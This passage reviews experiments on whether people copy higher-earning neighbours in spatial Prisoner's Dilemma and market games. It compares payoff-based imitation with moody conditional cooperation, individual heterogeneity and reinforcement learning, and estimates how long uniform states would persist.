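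An alternative explanation is "moody conditional cooperation", which does not depend on payoffs. People who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours cooperated. People who have just defected are less likely to cooperate, regardless of how many of their neighbours cooperated.

A cooperator who gives up because few neighbours cooperate is easy to mistake for someone copying a richer neighbour. In the experiment with 400 students, a cooperator with k cooperating neighbours earned €0.30 × k, and any defector next to that cooperator earned at least €0.70. The defector was therefore ahead by at least €0.70 if k was 0, €0.40 if it was 1 and €0.10 if it was 2. Because this minimum gap was larger when fewer neighbours cooperated, cooperators who gave up for that reason would seem to copy defectors more often when the gap was large.

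Grujić, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative analysis of spatial Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, compared the fixed-neighbour groups from the original experiment with larger experiments in Madrid (169 players) and Zaragoza (625 players). The Fermi rule fitted only the original experiment well. Even there, payoff differences didn't predict switching among players with the same number of cooperating neighbours. In simulations, moody conditional cooperators, who ignore payoffs, produced curves similar to those of the Fermi rule, but players who followed the Fermi rule didn't behave like moody conditional cooperators. Grujić and colleagues concluded that people don't seem to take their neighbours' payoffs into account. Traulsen, Semmann and Milinski, who had worked on the original experiment, were among the co-authors.

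A later experiment suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, had 144 people play 50 rounds on the same kind of grid. Eighty saw their neighbours' choices and payoffs, and 64 saw only the choices. Players could earn 0 to 24 points per round. The table gives the chance of switching implied by the paper's fitted model.

| Neighbours' payoff compared with the player's | 10 points less | Equal | 10 points more |
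|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs shown | 18% | 30% | 44% |
| Payoffs hidden | 25% | 30% | 36% |

Players switched more often when the payoff difference was larger, even when they couldn't see the difference. This increase was about 40% as steep as when payoffs were shown, so a large part of what looks like copying probably has another cause. But moody conditional cooperation alone doesn't explain why players responded more strongly when they saw the payoffs.

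The comparison isn't perfect, because players who know the rules can partly work out what their neighbours earned. Grujić and Lenaerts also point out that seeing unequal payoffs might make players react emotionally instead of deliberately deciding to copy. Whatever the reason, players often switched even when their neighbours had earned much less.

### What players are shown

Participants' payoffs in the market game depended on whom they could observe. The table compares average payoffs in the last 30 rounds with simulations in which players copied the best action 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random.

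| Players observe | Participants | Simulated players |
|---|---|---|
| The same role in other groups | 805 | 855 |
| Both | 691 | 591 |
| Their own rivals | 605 | 205 |

Copying rivals lowers payoffs because a player can get ahead of them by making everyone worse off. For example, if all three players choose the middle action, each earns 900. If one of them produces more, that player's payoff falls to 864, but the other two players' payoffs fall to 720. A rival who sees this will want to copy the higher output. Players who instead observe others in the same role in other groups compare 864 with 900 and have no reason to copy it.

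The participants' payoffs were in the predicted order, but the differences were much smaller than in the simulations. Apesteguia and colleagues also proved that the long-run outcome depends on whether players ever copy a worse action. If they never do, and mistakes are very rare, players who see only their rivals almost always end up producing so much that nobody earns anything. Under one of Schlag's rules for two observations, players sometimes copy worse actions, and any of the five uniform states can persist.

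*Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation* (2017) reports that people cooperated less when they were shown payoffs. The form of the information may matter less. Grujić and Lenaerts describe an earlier experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel, in which some players saw each neighbour's payoff and others saw only the average payoffs of neighbouring cooperators and defectors. The two groups behaved similarly.

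### One curve, many kinds of player

A curve that fits a group's behavior well may not describe any individual in the group. In the market game, about 10% of participants either copied the best action or kept their own in more than 80% of choices, while some copied no more often than a random process would. When Apesteguia and colleagues asked participants how they had decided, 31 answers described copying, 41 described choosing at random, and 33 described relying on their own past payoffs.

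Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, also describe most players as moody conditional cooperators. Some of the others defected more than 80% of the time, and a few cooperated more than 80% of the time. Population structure did not affect cooperation in this mix of players.

People also learn from their own results. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) compared several ways conditional cooperators might adjust their behaviour. Only reinforcement learning, in which people repeat what has worked for them, reproduced all the experimental results. In the market game, past success with an action also helped predict whether participants kept it, but the payoffs they observed still mattered.

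Several recent studies make it less plausible that everyone follows the same copying function, but they don't measure how often people copy someone who earned less in a game. Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, found that people can use others' choices even when people get different rewards from the same choice. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025) proposes that people learn from experience whom to copy instead of following a fixed rule. In *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), participants who could see both raw data and each other's opinions did better by imitating in moderation, although ideal statistical reasoners wouldn't imitate at all.

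### How long would a uniform state last?

If all 16 players in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues defected, each would have four defecting neighbours and so about a 25% chance of switching to cooperation. If they decided independently, the probability that everyone would defect again in the next round would be $0.75^{16}$, or 1%. Even if each player had only a 1% chance of experimenting each round, the group would stay uniform for about seven rounds on average.

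The previous section's method, which treats a population as almost always uniform, requires a much lower rate of experimentation. In a game without a stable mixture, 16 players would have to experiment well below 2.3% of the time. At 25%, a large Stag Hunt population would end up far from uniform, with about 31% stag hunters according to the replicator equation with mutation.

Uniform states could still matter if people experiment less over time. If the 4% decline per round continued indefinitely, each player would make only about ten choices in total that copying the best neighbour doesn't explain, so a group could eventually settle permanently in a uniform state. But 25 rounds are too few to support that extrapolation, and cooperation didn't die out in the longer experiments in Madrid and Zaragoza.

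Some of this switching may also not be a change of strategy. As Traulsen and colleagues note, people may randomize between their options, whereas most models treat each action as a separate strategy. If everyone's strategy were to cooperate a quarter of the time, the population would be uniform even though its members kept switching actions. The switching rates alone aren't enough to distinguish this from experimentation.

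Nearly all of this evidence on switching comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, although copying lower earners affects the long-run outcome more in Hawk-Dove. In 2014, Grujić and colleagues noted that few experiments had studied such games on networks.
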